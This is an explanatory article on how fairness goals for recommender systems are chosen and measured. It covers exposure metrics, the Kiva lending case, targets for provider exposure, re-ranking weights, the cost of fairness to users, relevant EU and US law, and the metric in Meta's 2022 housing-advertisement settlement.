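# How stakeholders agree on fairness goals for deployed recommender systems

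## What a recommender system distributes, and why its fairness is disputed

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person, such as songs, films, news stories, job advertisements, loans or other people. Most large online services run at least one. Nobody can look through a catalogue of millions, so the software's ordering largely determines what people come across, including which musicians they hear and which applicants a recruiter reads about. *Fairness and Discrimination in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research on search and recommendation, therefore treats fairness as a question of allocation, namely whether the system distributes its benefits and resources fairly among the people and organisations it affects.

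### How the list comes about

Large systems usually work in stages. First, a fast, rough filter cuts potentially millions of items to about 500 candidates, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work*. A slower model then scores each candidate for how well it is likely to suit the user at that moment. Researchers call this score predicted relevance, but in practice it mostly predicts what the user will do. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that YouTube's system estimates how long someone will watch a video, while Facebook's combines likes, reactions, reshares and comments. X, which released its code in January 2026, also ranks posts by the probability of engagement, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

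After sorting items by score, many companies adjust the ranking in a final step called re-ranking. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists diversity, fairness and monetisation among the goals of this step. In this design, fairness is a correction to a list that earlier stages built for another purpose, and re-ranking can only move items that those stages kept. Some newer systems merge the stages. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a single model that proposes items and orders them, along with several deployed systems whose developers tune one generative model directly against the service's objectives. A company that builds its system this way has to include its fairness goal in the training objective or add a re-ranking step at the end.

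What people do with the list becomes data for the next round of predictions. Engagement is an attractive target because a platform learns at once whether a customer clicked, but can't easily tell whether one suggestion kept that customer for a year. An item that was never shown has no clicks, so the model has little evidence in its favour. The choice of signal also matters. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by clicks, and misleading thumbnails spread until the company switched to watch time.

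A high position is valuable because people read from the top and stop partway. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so a post near the bottom was likely to go unseen. *Exposure* is the attention an item can expect from the positions in which the system shows it, and researchers compute it by giving each position a weight. Exposure is limited. As *Equity by Design?* (2026) points out, a film is either in someone's top ten or not. Two equally good songs cannot both come first in one list, so at best they take turns. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026), an employee of the lending site Kiva made the same point using the example of a farmers' market that rotates its vendors so that each gets a good stall for part of the year.

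A small loss of exposure may also grow into a large one. The Knight essay simulates a social network in which the platform makes users less likely to see a certain post. Cutting the probability by 10% hardly changed how far the post travelled, but cutting it by 20% shrank its reach tenfold. This is a toy model, and the essay cautions against relying on the exact numbers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a slightly worse position means only a slightly smaller audience.

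The benefits of exposure depend on the service; for a musician, they are streaming revenue and reputation. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) notes that many businesses and individuals depend on recommender systems for income. It cites simulations in which unfair treatment gives providers, especially niche ones, a reason to change what they make to suit the recommender.

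### Consumers, providers and the platform

A stakeholder is anyone who affects the system or is affected by it. Consumers receive the recommendations. Providers are the people or organisations whose items, content or profiles the system recommends. The platform is the organisation that runs the system.

Fairness towards consumers mostly concerns the quality of recommendations. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2026) describes it as ensuring that all users are equally satisfied with what they get. A music service fails at this if it models some listeners' tastes systematically worse than others'. Fairness towards providers mostly concerns exposure. A job seeker, for example, can be both a consumer, when a job site suggests vacancies, and a provider, when the site ranks profiles for recruiters. Good treatment in one role doesn't guarantee good treatment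 in the other.

*Equity by Design?* argues that fairness has to coexist with a platform's commercial viability, and that companies are unlikely to adopt a method that ignores their incentives. That prediction is probably right, but it doesn't mean that fairness entitles the platform to its profit margins. The two ideas are easy to confuse because the platform is usually also the party that decides.

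*Recommending With, Not For* (2025) adds developers and *subjects* to the list. Subjects are the people an item is about, such as a community in the news. A subject may never use the service, so the click data may contain no information about what that person would want.

### Kiva, where several of the studies took place

Kiva is a US nonprofit that lets the public lend small sums to people with poor access to banks. In Kiva's example, Margarita needs $1,000 to expand a tortilla business in El Salvador and applies to CrediCampo, a local microfinance institution. CrediCampo pays out the loan and posts it on Kiva's website, where 32 people fund it in shares of $25 or more. Kiva then sends their money to CrediCampo. As Margarita repays the loan, the lenders get their money back and can lend it again. They earn no interest, though most borrowers pay interest to the local institution.

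The four parties are lenders, borrowers, lending partners such as CrediCampo, and the organisation itself, which wants money to keep moving. In the terms above, lenders are the consumers, and borrowers and lending partners are both providers.

By 2026 Kiva had channelled $2.4 billion into 2.9 million loans, including $166 million in 2025, according to Kiva's *Finances*. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues report 2.1 million lenders, 79 countries and 6 million borrowers, though Kiva's own page gives 6 million as the number of "people impacted". Kiva reports that, across all partners since 2005, the average loan is $410 and takes 9.21 days to fund, and 79% of loans go to women.

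*The Many Faces of Fairness* (Smith, Buhayh and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of how lenders find these loans. Each loan has a page with a photograph, the borrower's story, the amount still needed and the partner's repayment record. Lenders can search with filters or browse a personal page of carousels, which are horizontal rows of ten to twelve loans under headings such as "Trending now". At the time of the study, a machine learning system chose the carousels and their order for all lenders, and most carousels then arranged their loans by each lender's history. Kiva also emails recommendations to lenders when they have repaid money they can lend again.

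A loan typically stays listed for 30 days, or until lenders have funded it. If it misses its target, the outcome depends on the contract. Kiva's *Field Partner Updates FAQ* explains that under fixed funding the loan gets nothing and the lenders get their money back, while under flexible funding the partner receives whatever was raised. In most cases the borrower already has the cash, so Smith and colleagues conclude that fairer exposure on the site is more likely to help later borrowers than the one pictured.

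Kiva is a favorable setting for studying fairness because its concern with fairness comes from its charitable mission rather than a regulator, and its staff discuss it openly. A company with shareholders may struggle with fairness work that goes smoothly at Kiva, and is unlikely to find the difficult parts any easier.

### Groups and individuals

*Group fairness* concerns differences between groups. For example, users of different ages should get equally good recommendations on average. *Individual fairness* means treating similar cases similarly, whatever their group, so two songs that suit a listener equally well should get about the same exposure over time.

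A recommender can treat groups about equally while treating individuals very unequally. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) had four language models recommend films, jobs and music artists, and scored how good each user's list was. They measured inequality in these scores with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. For one model on the film data, the index was 0.13 between the average scores of twelve groups formed by gender, age and occupation, but 0.71 across individuals, because list quality varied widely within each group.

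That gap is partly arithmetic, because only about 38% of users got even one hit in their list of ten, and when more than six in ten people score zero, the individual index cannot fall below about 0.6. Inequality between groups was also high on the job data, where the same model scored 0.83 between groups, many of them tiny, and 0.96 across individuals. But the film result shows that a platform can report near-equality between women and men, or young and old, while omitting most of the inequality among its users.

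### A dispute that better data will not end

Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues call fairness an "essentially contested concept". The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the phrase in 1956 for words such as "art" and "democracy", and Deirdre Mulligan and colleagues applied it to fairness in computing in 2019. Such a word is a term of praise for something with several parts, which reasonable people rank differently. They know that others use the word in other ways, and they keep arguing for their own use.

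People can disagree about what is fair even when they agree on the facts and neither side is misusing the word. This differs from vagueness, which a committee can fix. It could set the limit for "a small loan" at $500, and nobody would be much worse off. Kiva makes some loans in the United States directly, without a partner. Kiva's *Due diligence* gives a repayment rate of 72.8% for these loans and 97.1% for loans through partners. Suppose two employees who both know these figures argue over whether the site should show direct US loans less. One thinks it unfair to lenders to push loans that often go unpaid. The other thinks it unfair to hold borrowers' risk against them on a site that exists for people whom banks turn away. More precise repayment rates would not settle their argument.

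Gallie held that the parties to such a dispute share a concept, rather than talking past each other, because they look back to a common exemplar. For fairness, the nearest thing to an exemplar is probably the maxim "treat like cases alike", which Ekstrand and colleagues take from Aristotle. Both employees accept it but disagree about which cases are alike.

The economist Hervé Moulin's four concepts of fairness, also set out in the survey, can lead to very different answers. Applied to loans on a page, *exogenous rights* might give every listing an equal share of exposure, because each partner was promised one. *Compensation* would give more to borrowers who start with a disadvantage. *Reward* favours partners with a good record, and *fitness* shows each loan to the lenders most likely to want it, which is roughly what an ordinary recommender system already does. Research on providers has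 a similar split. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) contrasts exposure in proportion to some sign of merit, such as relevance or catalogue size, with max-min fairness, which prioritises improvements for the worst-off provider. An organisation can give good reasons for choosing one of these, but there is no established correct answer.

### From a goal to a change in the ranking

Several steps connect the word "fair" to a change in the list a user sees. A *fairness goal* says in ordinary words what should be fair, and to whom. A *definition* makes the goal precise enough to tell whether the system meets it. A *metric* is a number, computed from data, that represents how far the system meets the definition, and a *threshold* is the value at which people agree to call the system fair enough. This process is usually called operationalisation. An *intervention*, such as re-ranking,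 then tries to bring the metric up to the threshold. The example below is invented.

| Step | Example for a lending site | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Borrowers in every region should have a fair chance of being seen | Whose interests count, and which differences between people matter |
| Definition | Loans get the same average exposure whatever their region | Which principle applies: equal shares, need, merit or likely use |
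| Metric | Exposure per loan in the worst-placed region, divided by that in the best-placed | Which inequalities the number may ignore, such as those within a region |
| Threshold | At least 0.9 | How much inequality is tolerable, given what it costs to reduce it |
| Intervention | Re-rank lists to lift loans from regions that fall short | Who bears the cost, and how far to override lenders' tastes |

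Every step involves value judgements, but the later steps also depend heavily on facts. Counting can establish whether the ratio is 0.7 or 0.9, and an experiment can show whether re-ranking changes it and how many lenders leave.

The judgement involved in choosing a metric is the easiest to overlook because it looks like a technical choice. *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings* (2026) observes that definitions of fairness are sometimes incompatible and that each carries implicit normative judgements. It then adopts a parity ratio, which compares outcomes between groups, because such measures are common and simple. That reason is sensible in a modelling study, but a provider who has lost half their audience would want a better one. Rampisela adds that researchers have used many of these metrics without examining them. For some, nobody had worked out which recommendations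 would earn the best or worst score, and others fail in certain cases because they divide by zero. If the system cannot reach the top of a metric's scale, a threshold of 0.9 means little.

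## The choices a fairness method needs before it can run

Most fairness methods for recommender systems are optimisers. They look for the ranking that serves users best while satisfying a fairness rule, and a person has to write that rule. The program in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) takes a relevance score for every item and a weight for every position, and calculates how often each item should appear in each position. It then draws rankings at random with those frequencies, so the result is fair on average but not in every list. The fairness rule is one extra equation with a coefficient for each item. One set of coefficients makes the average exposure of two groups equal, and another makes it proportional to their average relevance. The program runs equally well with either, and Singh and Joachims don't claim that any of their rules is the correct one for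 a given service.

### Putting a number on exposure

To compute exposure, researchers need a curve for how attention falls as people read down a list. A common choice is

exposure = 1 / log2(1 + rank)

which gives the first position a weight of 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.50 and the tenth 0.29. A group's exposure is the sum, or sometimes the average, over its items.

Singh and Joachims illustrate the formula with six applicants for a software job. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, where 0.77 means that 77% of employers would find that applicant relevant. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first. The men then average 0.71 in exposure and the women 0.39, which is 45% less, although the groups differ by only 0.03 in average relevance. (Singh and Joachims put the gap at 30%, which seems to be the difference between the two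 averages, 0.32, and not the women's relative loss.)

The size of the exposure gap depends on the attention curve. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2021) describes several other curves, including some that fall by a constant fraction at each step. If attention halved from one position to the next, the women in the example would get 88% less exposure than the men. How quickly attention falls is a question of fact, and a platform can estimate its own curve by experiment, for instance by swapping items between positions and counting clicks.

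Researchers often add up exposure over many lists, so that items can take turns at the top. In the version that *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) calls amortised equity of attention, over a series of rankings, each item's total attention should be proportional to its total relevance.

### Three targets for providers

Suppose an online marketplace wants to be fair to new sellers, who supply 30% of the items in its catalogue and get 10% of the exposure. Their items have 20% of the estimated relevance, meaning that their relevance scores add up to 20% of the total for all items.

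The method also needs a target for how much exposure new sellers should get. Raj and Ekstrand list three kinds of target that researchers use. New sellers are due 50% of exposure if the two groups should have equal shares, 30% if exposure should be proportional to each group's share of the catalogue, and 20% if it should be proportional to relevance. The table shows how a ratio metric would score the marketplace under each target, before and after a change that doubles new sellers' exposure. The metric divides the exposure each group gets by the exposure it is due, then divides the result for new sellers by the result for established sellers. A score of 1 means that the target is met.

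| Target | New sellers' due share | Score at 10% of exposure | Score at 20% of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure per group | 50% | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| In proportion to catalogue | 30% | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| In proportion to relevance | 20% | 0.44 | 1.00 |

Raising new sellers' share of exposure to 20% meets one target and fails two. The marketplace could truthfully say that it now treats new sellers fairly, while a new seller could correctly object that the average new listing still gets only 58% as much exposure as an established one.

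A target of equal exposure per group makes sense for two sides of a referendum campaign, but it is odd for sellers, since newcomers with 2% of the catalogue would still be due half the attention. A target based on catalogue share gives every listing an equal claim to exposure, which is simple to explain but rewards anyone who splits one product into ten listings. A target based on relevance protects shoppers from goods they don't want, but it relies entirely on the relevance scores. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) associates targets of this kind with a "what you see is what you get" view, which takes such scores at face value.

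The technical names don't help much in choosing, because two teams could agree on "demographic parity" and then build different systems. Singh and Joachims use the term for equal average exposure per item, which in the marketplace means 30%. Raj and Ekstrand write the same measure with each group's total exposure, which would make the target 50%.

A rule can also require something other than its wording suggests. Singh and Joachims's third constraint, that each group's expected clicks should be proportional to its relevance, sounds like the strictest merit rule. But in their model, an item's expected clicks are its exposure multiplied by its relevance. If all the items within a group are equally relevant, relevance cancels out, so the constraint requires the same average exposure per item in each group, and new sellers would be due 30% again.

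### One target for consumers

For consumers, the usual target is equal recommendation quality. Researchers score each user's list by how many suitable items it contains and how near the top those items appear, then compare the average scores of two groups. In *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation*, Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2022) cite several studies in which quality differed between demographic groups.

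Equal recommendation quality doesn't resolve every fairness complaint. A job site might give women and men equally relevant lists and still show women more of the low-paid vacancies, so Wu and colleagues also measure which kinds of job each group sees. A platform can also close a quality gap by making the better lists worse. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, discuss this for shopping sites, where very active users tend to get better recommendations because the system has more data about them. They doubt that this difference is unfair in itself, and suggest that it might instead be unfair to lower the quality of active users' lists on purpose. The complaint would be stronger if the less active users had fewer opportunities to use the service in the first place, even though the quality scores would be the same.

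### The weight that moves a seller up the list

Once the marketplace has a target, it needs a way to change the list. A simple re-ranker gives each item a new score and sorts by it:

score = (1 − λ) × relevance + λ × (1 if the seller is new, otherwise 0)

The weight λ (lambda) runs from 0, where only relevance counts, to 1, where only newness does. If a new seller's lamp has relevance 0.70 and an established seller's lamp has relevance 0.80, the new lamp scores 0.70 + 0.30λ and the established one scores 0.80 − 0.80λ. The new lamp moves ahead when 1.10λ exceeds 0.10, or when λ is more than 1/11 (about 0.09).

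Being new is worth λ/(1 − λ) points of relevance. At λ = 1/11 that is 0.10, and at λ = 1/3 it is 0.50, enough to rank a new lamp with relevance 0.35 above an older one with 0.80. If relevance is the share of shoppers who would want the item, a marketplace that sets λ at 1/11 accepts that a newcomer may get the better position even when up to ten more shoppers in every hundred would have wanted the rival product. The marketplace needs a reason for choosing that value of λ, or any other.

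One common choice is an accuracy budget, which limits how much ranking quality can be lost to improve fairness. Liu and Burke (2018), in *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking*, tested a re-ranker on eight months of lending data from Kiva. They treated the world's regions as providers and gave a loan a bonus if its region did not yet appear in the lender's list. Before re-ranking, Asia and Africa received 69% of recommendations and Oceania 0.2%. The average list included 34% of the regions, or fewer than three of the eight. When Liu and Burke allowed a 5% loss in ranking quality, re-ranking raised that average to about 70%.

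That is a large gain for a small loss, although coverage is a lenient measure because a single loan at the bottom of a list counts as full coverage of its region. The 5% is harder to defend. Liu and Burke believe it may be reasonable, and add that people rate things inconsistently, so a small drop in measured accuracy may not be a real loss. If so, lenders have little reason to object, but that doesn't show that 70% coverage is fair to borrowers in neglected regions.

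Nor could stakeholders simply agree on a value of λ and apply it everywhere. In Liu and Burke's tests on a set of film ratings, the λ that used up the 5% budget was 0.06 with one underlying recommender and 6.94 with another, because the two produced scores on different scales. (In their formula λ can exceed 1.)

Another answer is to plot accuracy against fairness for many weights and choose the point where the curve bends. *When Popularity Fails* (2026) does this with film ratings and calls the chosen weight a point of "optimal balance" because beyond it, each further gain in fairness reduces accuracy much more. Knowing where this happens is useful, but it may not change what people think is fair. If the marketplace's curve bends when new sellers have 17% of exposure, anyone who thought new sellers were due 30% would learn that the remaining 13 points require a large loss of accuracy, and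 could still think the marketplace should accept that loss.

A more direct method is to set the target first and adjust λ until the system reaches it. Choosing λ is then an engineering problem again, but the choice is only as well justified as the target, so the argument has to be about who is owed what.

### A checklist

In the marketplace example so far, people rather than a program have made many decisions. The table lists each one with two answers that reasonable people might give.

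| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whose fairness? | Sellers | Shoppers |
| Which groups? | Sellers in their first 90 days | Sellers with fewer than 50 sales |
| Which good? | Exposure | Sales |
| Which target? | Share of catalogue | Share of relevance |
| What counts as merit? | Predicted clicks | Buyers' satisfaction after delivery |
| Over what period? | Each day | The seller's first year |
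| What cost to others? | No group of shoppers loses more than 2% in quality | Any loss, if only established sellers bear it |
| What tolerance? | Within 2 percentage points of the target | At least 80% of the target |

The choices affect one another. Defining "new" as under 90 days instead of under 50 sales changes the 30% catalogue share, and therefore the target. Fairness is easier to achieve when measured over a long period, because lucky and unlucky days cancel out, but extra exposure in October doesn't help a seller who ran out of money in March.

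The row on cost includes the question of which users make sacrifices for fairness. Liu and Burke's personalised version gives a larger fairness bonus in the lists of users whose past choices ranged over many providers, on the theory that they will mind less. Farastu, Mattei and Burke later pointed out that this puts the burden of fairness on flexible people and gives everyone a reason to appear fussier than they are.

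Other services need different checklist answers. A news service that reused the marketplace's answers would not measure, for example, whether its system rewards the journalists who did the original investigation or sends readers to outlets that repeated it. Ekstrand and colleagues list this among the fairness questions for news.

People who build these systems run into the same questions. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) reports interviews with machine learning practitioners at large technology companies. The practitioners found researchers' metrics hard to adapt to their work, and half had difficulty reusing their own companies' existing fairness metrics. One said each module of the recommender needed its own kind of correction. The study also cites earlier research in which practitioners did not know which stakeholders to put first, or whether to measure all recommendations or only the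 top of the list.

### Why data cannot supply the answers

Data can show that new sellers get 10% of exposure and how raising that to 20% or 30% would affect shoppers, but it can't show which of the three shares new sellers should get.

One way around this is to award exposure by merit and measure merit with the system's relevance scores, as many fairness rules do. Engineers developed those scores to put useful results at the top for the searcher. Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), who examine this practice in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, suspect that researchers have reused the scores for fairness out of convenience.

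A fairness method also requires a choice about whose benefit the relevance score should measure. On a hiring site, job seekers benefit from being seen by employers who are likely to make an offer, while employers benefit from seeing qualified candidates who will stay. Scores based on these two benefits could rank people quite differently, so a platform that ranks by relevance has already chosen whose benefit to prioritize.

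Systems also have to estimate relevance, and they do so mostly from clicks. Suppose new sellers in the marketplace get 10% of the exposure, and their goods are as appealing as everyone else's, so a shopper who sees one is just as likely to click. New sellers will then get 10% of the clicks. If the system treats raw clicks as relevance, it will assign them 10% of the relevance, which matches their share of exposure, and the metric will show perfect fairness. Because new sellers were underexposed in the past, the metric now counts a smaller share of exposure as fair.

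Engineers correct for this problem by dividing an item's clicks by the estimated chance that anybody looked at it. In the example, a perfect correction would raise new sellers' share of relevance from 10% to 30%, tripling the exposure they are due with no change in clicks. But the correction needs the right attention curve, and it can't help an item that no one has seen. Balagopalan and colleagues propose that relevance scores should be credible, consistent, stable, comparable between items, and available for every item before anyone uses them to distribute exposure. In simulations, scores inferred from clicks failed on comparability and availability. The resulting error in the fairness measurements varied by dataset, so a platform would have to check its own data.

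Even perfectly estimated relevance scores can reflect prejudice. Singh and Joachims observe in a footnote that the men's advantage of 0.03 in the job example might exist because 3% of employers are biased against women. The scores would then accurately reflect what employers want, but someone would still have to decide whether a biased employer's preferences should count towards a woman's merit. Collecting more clicks from the same employers would not settle that question.

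### How researchers have made these choices

Deldjoo and colleagues read 157 papers on fairness in recommendation and recorded how each one set up its problem. Most of the researchers treated the goal as given. They usually assumed a target distribution, or left it for someone else to set, and then showed that their algorithm could reach it. Few stated the moral claim behind the target or who was making it.

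The choice of data shows the same pattern. Over a third of the papers used MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, although some versions contain no sensitive attributes such as gender. Researchers who have only ratings often group films or users by popularity, and treat recommending obscure films more often as fairer. Deldjoo and colleagues found little sign of public debate about whether that is fair, and note that some films are obscure because they aren't very good. Researchers still use MovieLens, and *When Popularity Fails* found its "optimal balance" on this data in November 2026.

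Of the 83 technical papers whose experiments the survey classified, only six involved people and three reported field tests. In one of the studies with people, according to the survey, Wang and colleagues removed bias from a job recommender without losing accuracy, but participants preferred the original recommendations. This doesn't prove the correction wrong, because people can prefer an unfair list. But the better fairness score didn't predict what users would welcome, and experiments without people may miss this kind of mismatch.

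An algorithm that can reach any fairness target is useful even if its inventor doesn't know which target a particular marketplace will choose. Problems arise when a company adopts the inventor's example target along with the algorithm.

### What fairness to providers costs users

Theory has made the most progress on the choice of what to give up for fairness. In *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (NeurIPS 2024), Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg asked when fairness to items makes users worse off. In their model, the system recommends one item to each user. It guarantees the worst-off item a fraction γ (gamma) of the most that any policy could guarantee it, then does as well as possible for the worst-off user.

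How much item fairness hurts listeners depends on how much their tastes differ. If half the listeners love one song and half love another, the system can give everyone their favourite and both songs do as well as they can, so fairness makes no listener worse off. If all listeners love the first song and get almost nothing from the second, every play given to the second is nearly a total loss for whoever hears it. Greenwood and colleagues proved more generally that, for two groups of users with opposite tastes, maximal item fairness hurts users less as the groups approach equal size.

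They checked this with a prototype that recommended new computer science papers to researchers, judging relevance by similarity to each researcher's earlier work. They drew repeated samples of 500 researchers and 200 papers. On average, guaranteeing item fairness up to about 90% of its maximum made recommendations only slightly less relevant for the worst-off researcher, but relevance fell steeply beyond that point. The loss was larger among researchers with similar interests. Greenwood and colleagues conclude that a platform should apply item fairness across its whole population rather than separately within each niche.

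New users may be an exception. A system with no data on someone assumes average tastes, so it predicts that the person has only mild preferences. Showing unpopular items to new users therefore appears to do the least harm. Greenwood and colleagues proved that in the worst case this can leave new users with almost nothing of value. In the paper-recommending prototype this didn't happen on average, but only because the worst-off new user was already so badly served that item fairness made little difference.

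The result assumes one recommendation per user, as Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge. A later paper, *Equity by Design?*, repeated the exercise with lists of one, five and ten items on film ratings, Amazon reviews and simulated data. With one item, fairness to producers again barely reduced user utility. With ten items and the strictest guarantee, average user utility fell by 15–25%. It may be easy to find a neglected producer who matches a person's first choice, but the other nine places must go to items the person likes less and less, so the total loss grows.

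Neither study establishes how much a real service would lose by guaranteeing fairness. *Equity by Design?* treats all ten positions as equally visible, so it ignores the extra attention that items at the top of a list receive. In its simulation, moderate guarantees, at around 30–60% of the maximum, raised the share of stock sold because purchases spread over more producers before the popular ones sold out. Only a live test could show whether real shoppers behave that way. Both studies define fairness as a guarantee for the worst-off provider, so their figures don't apply directly to a marketplace that has chosen catalogue share instead.

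The theory can still help people agree on a goal. It suggests that users and providers may conflict less than either side fears when tastes are varied and the guarantee is moderate. A platform can estimate the losses under several targets before anyone commits to one. Those who would bear the losses and those who would benefit can then decide whether, for example, a 15% loss for users is too much.

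### Finding problems without an agreed goal

One might object that this asks too much, because a company can detect problems by running a few standard metrics without an agreed definition of fairness.

The marketplace example supports the objection. New sellers get 10% of exposure, which is below a target of 50%, 30% or 20%. People who disagree about the target can therefore agree that the current figure is too low, and the company can start raising it while they debate the target. Standard metrics can also reveal patterns that nobody was looking for. Wu and colleagues built six miniature job recommenders that scored about the same on a metric comparing individual jobs with individual candidates. Their scores on group metrics differed because some of the recommenders made errors mainly on one group of candidates or one kind of job.

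Even this use of the metrics requires care. *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (2025), which summarises several studies of fairness metrics for recommender systems, reports that some stay close to zero however fair or unfair the system is. Others duplicate each other, so three similar scores may amount to one piece of evidence. A sensible company would use a small set of metrics that covers fairness to both groups and individuals, and first test each one on recommendation lists it has deliberately made unfair.

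A metric can usefully prompt somebody to look for a problem even if it doesn't capture what anyone means by fairness. It is less useful once the company starts fixing the problem. When new sellers reach 20% of exposure, the relevance metric is 1.00 and the catalogue metric is 0.58, so the company has to decide which one it is trying to satisfy.

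## What law and legal settlements have already fixed

The marketplace was free to choose any of the three shares for its new sellers because discrimination law does not protect people for being new to selling. If the two groups had been women and men looking for work, some of those shares might have been illegal. In *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) classify the agencies that enforce such laws as third-party stakeholders whose requirements bind the platform. They add that these requirements are hard to state in general terms because legal regimes differ.

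### European duties

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, is the EU law that deals most directly with recommender systems. Article 27 requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must say which criteria matter most and why, and how users can change the parameters. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. At least once a year, these larger platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to the right to non-discrimination, and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

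None of these articles specifies a fairness metric. A platform that truthfully says it ranks videos by predicted watch time can satisfy Article 27, however unequal the resulting exposure is. The version without profiling gives users a choice but doesn't guarantee providers fair exposure. A newest-first feed, for instance, favours whoever posts most often. The risk assessment comes closest to a fairness duty because the platform has to look for discrimination. The platform still chooses what to measure, although auditors and the European Commission can challenge that choice.

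The AI Act is stricter about hiring. It classes AI for recruitment as high-risk, including systems that filter applications, evaluate candidates or place targeted job advertisements. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025) describes one such system, which Jobindex, the operator of Denmark's largest job portal, uses to suggest candidates to its recruiters from a database of over 160,000 CVs. Companies that supply these systems must manage risks, check their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and make human oversight possible, but the Act sets no numerical limit on bias.

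These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, and those for recruitment now apply from December 2, 2027.

Equality law already covers hiring, whether or not an algorithm is involved, and the amendment did not postpone it. EU directives prohibit direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. They also prohibit indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A claimant can use statistics to show the disadvantage, but the directives set no threshold for how large it must be.

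Whether discrimination is illegal depends on both the sector and the characteristic. EU law bans ethnic discrimination in housing and in goods and services as well as in work and training, but it bans discrimination based on age, religion, disability or sexual orientation only in work and training. National laws often go further.

These laws also restrict how a platform can pursue fairness. A job site that gave every woman a ranking bonus, as the marketplace's re-ranker did for every new seller, would be treating individuals differently because of their sex, which EU law permits only in limited forms of positive action. Data protection law forbids processing data on ethnicity, religion or health unless an exception applies, so a platform may not have the data to compute its preferred metric.

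### Jobs, homes and dates in American law

US federal anti-discrimination law is divided by sector. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers employment, and the Fair Housing Act covers the sale, rental and advertising of homes. Both prohibit deliberate unequal treatment and can also cover *disparate impact*, where a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Private plaintiffs can still bring such cases because an executive order can't repeal a statute.

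Employment law had a numerical threshold for disparities between groups long before recommender systems. Guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 treated a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The threshold was a rule of thumb for deciding which cases to look into, so an employer could still lose in court after meeting it or justify a practice that fell short of it.

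Title VII answers the question Singh and Joachims raised about biased employers. An employer may not favor men except in the rare jobs where sex is a genuine requirement, so clicks that reflect a preference for male applicants are poor evidence of merit. A job site that ranks people by those clicks risks helping employers discriminate, though its own liability may depend on whether a court treats it as an employment agency.

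A preference for one sex or age group is usually lawful on a dating site. A woman may ask to see only men, or only men under 40, and the recommender may learn from her choices, because no federal discrimination law governs whom people date. This exemption doesn't cover how the company itself treats its customers. In 2018 a California appeals court let a suit proceed against Tinder for charging users over 30 higher prices, under the state's law on equal treatment by businesses. A man who gets few matches because of his age may well think that unfair, and the company may change the ranking if it agrees.

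### How Meta's housing advertisements got a numerical target

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes the suit as the government's first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The government objected to tools that let advertisers choose audiences by protected traits, and to a tool that found people resembling an advertiser's existing customers. It also objected to delivery, the step in which Meta's algorithms decide who in the chosen audience sees the advertisement. Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity can skew delivery between demographic groups even when the advertiser has not targeted any of those groups.

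The parties filed a settlement on the same day as the complaint. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing, paid a penalty of $115,054 and promised to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) for housing advertisements. The agreement did not set numerical compliance metrics. Meta had to report on its tests every month, and if the two sides had not agreed on the metrics by the end of 2022, the settlement would have become void and the government could have gone back to court. They agreed in January 2023, after a short extension.

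The metric compares two audiences. The *eligible audience* is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta's services in the past 30 days. The *actual audience* is those who see the housing advertisement. Meta counts impressions (single showings of an advertisement) and works out each group's share of them:

variance = ½ × the sum, over groups, of |share of eligible impressions − share of actual impressions|

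Suppose women saw 60% of all the advertisements shown to the eligible audience last month. If women then receive 45% of a housing advertisement's impressions, the variance is ½ × (15 + 15), or 15%, which is the share of impressions that would have to move from men to women to match the baseline. Because the baseline weights people by how many advertisements they see, women could account for 60% of it while being only half of the eligible users. The baseline doesn't account for who is likely to click, which rules out a target based on predicted relevance.

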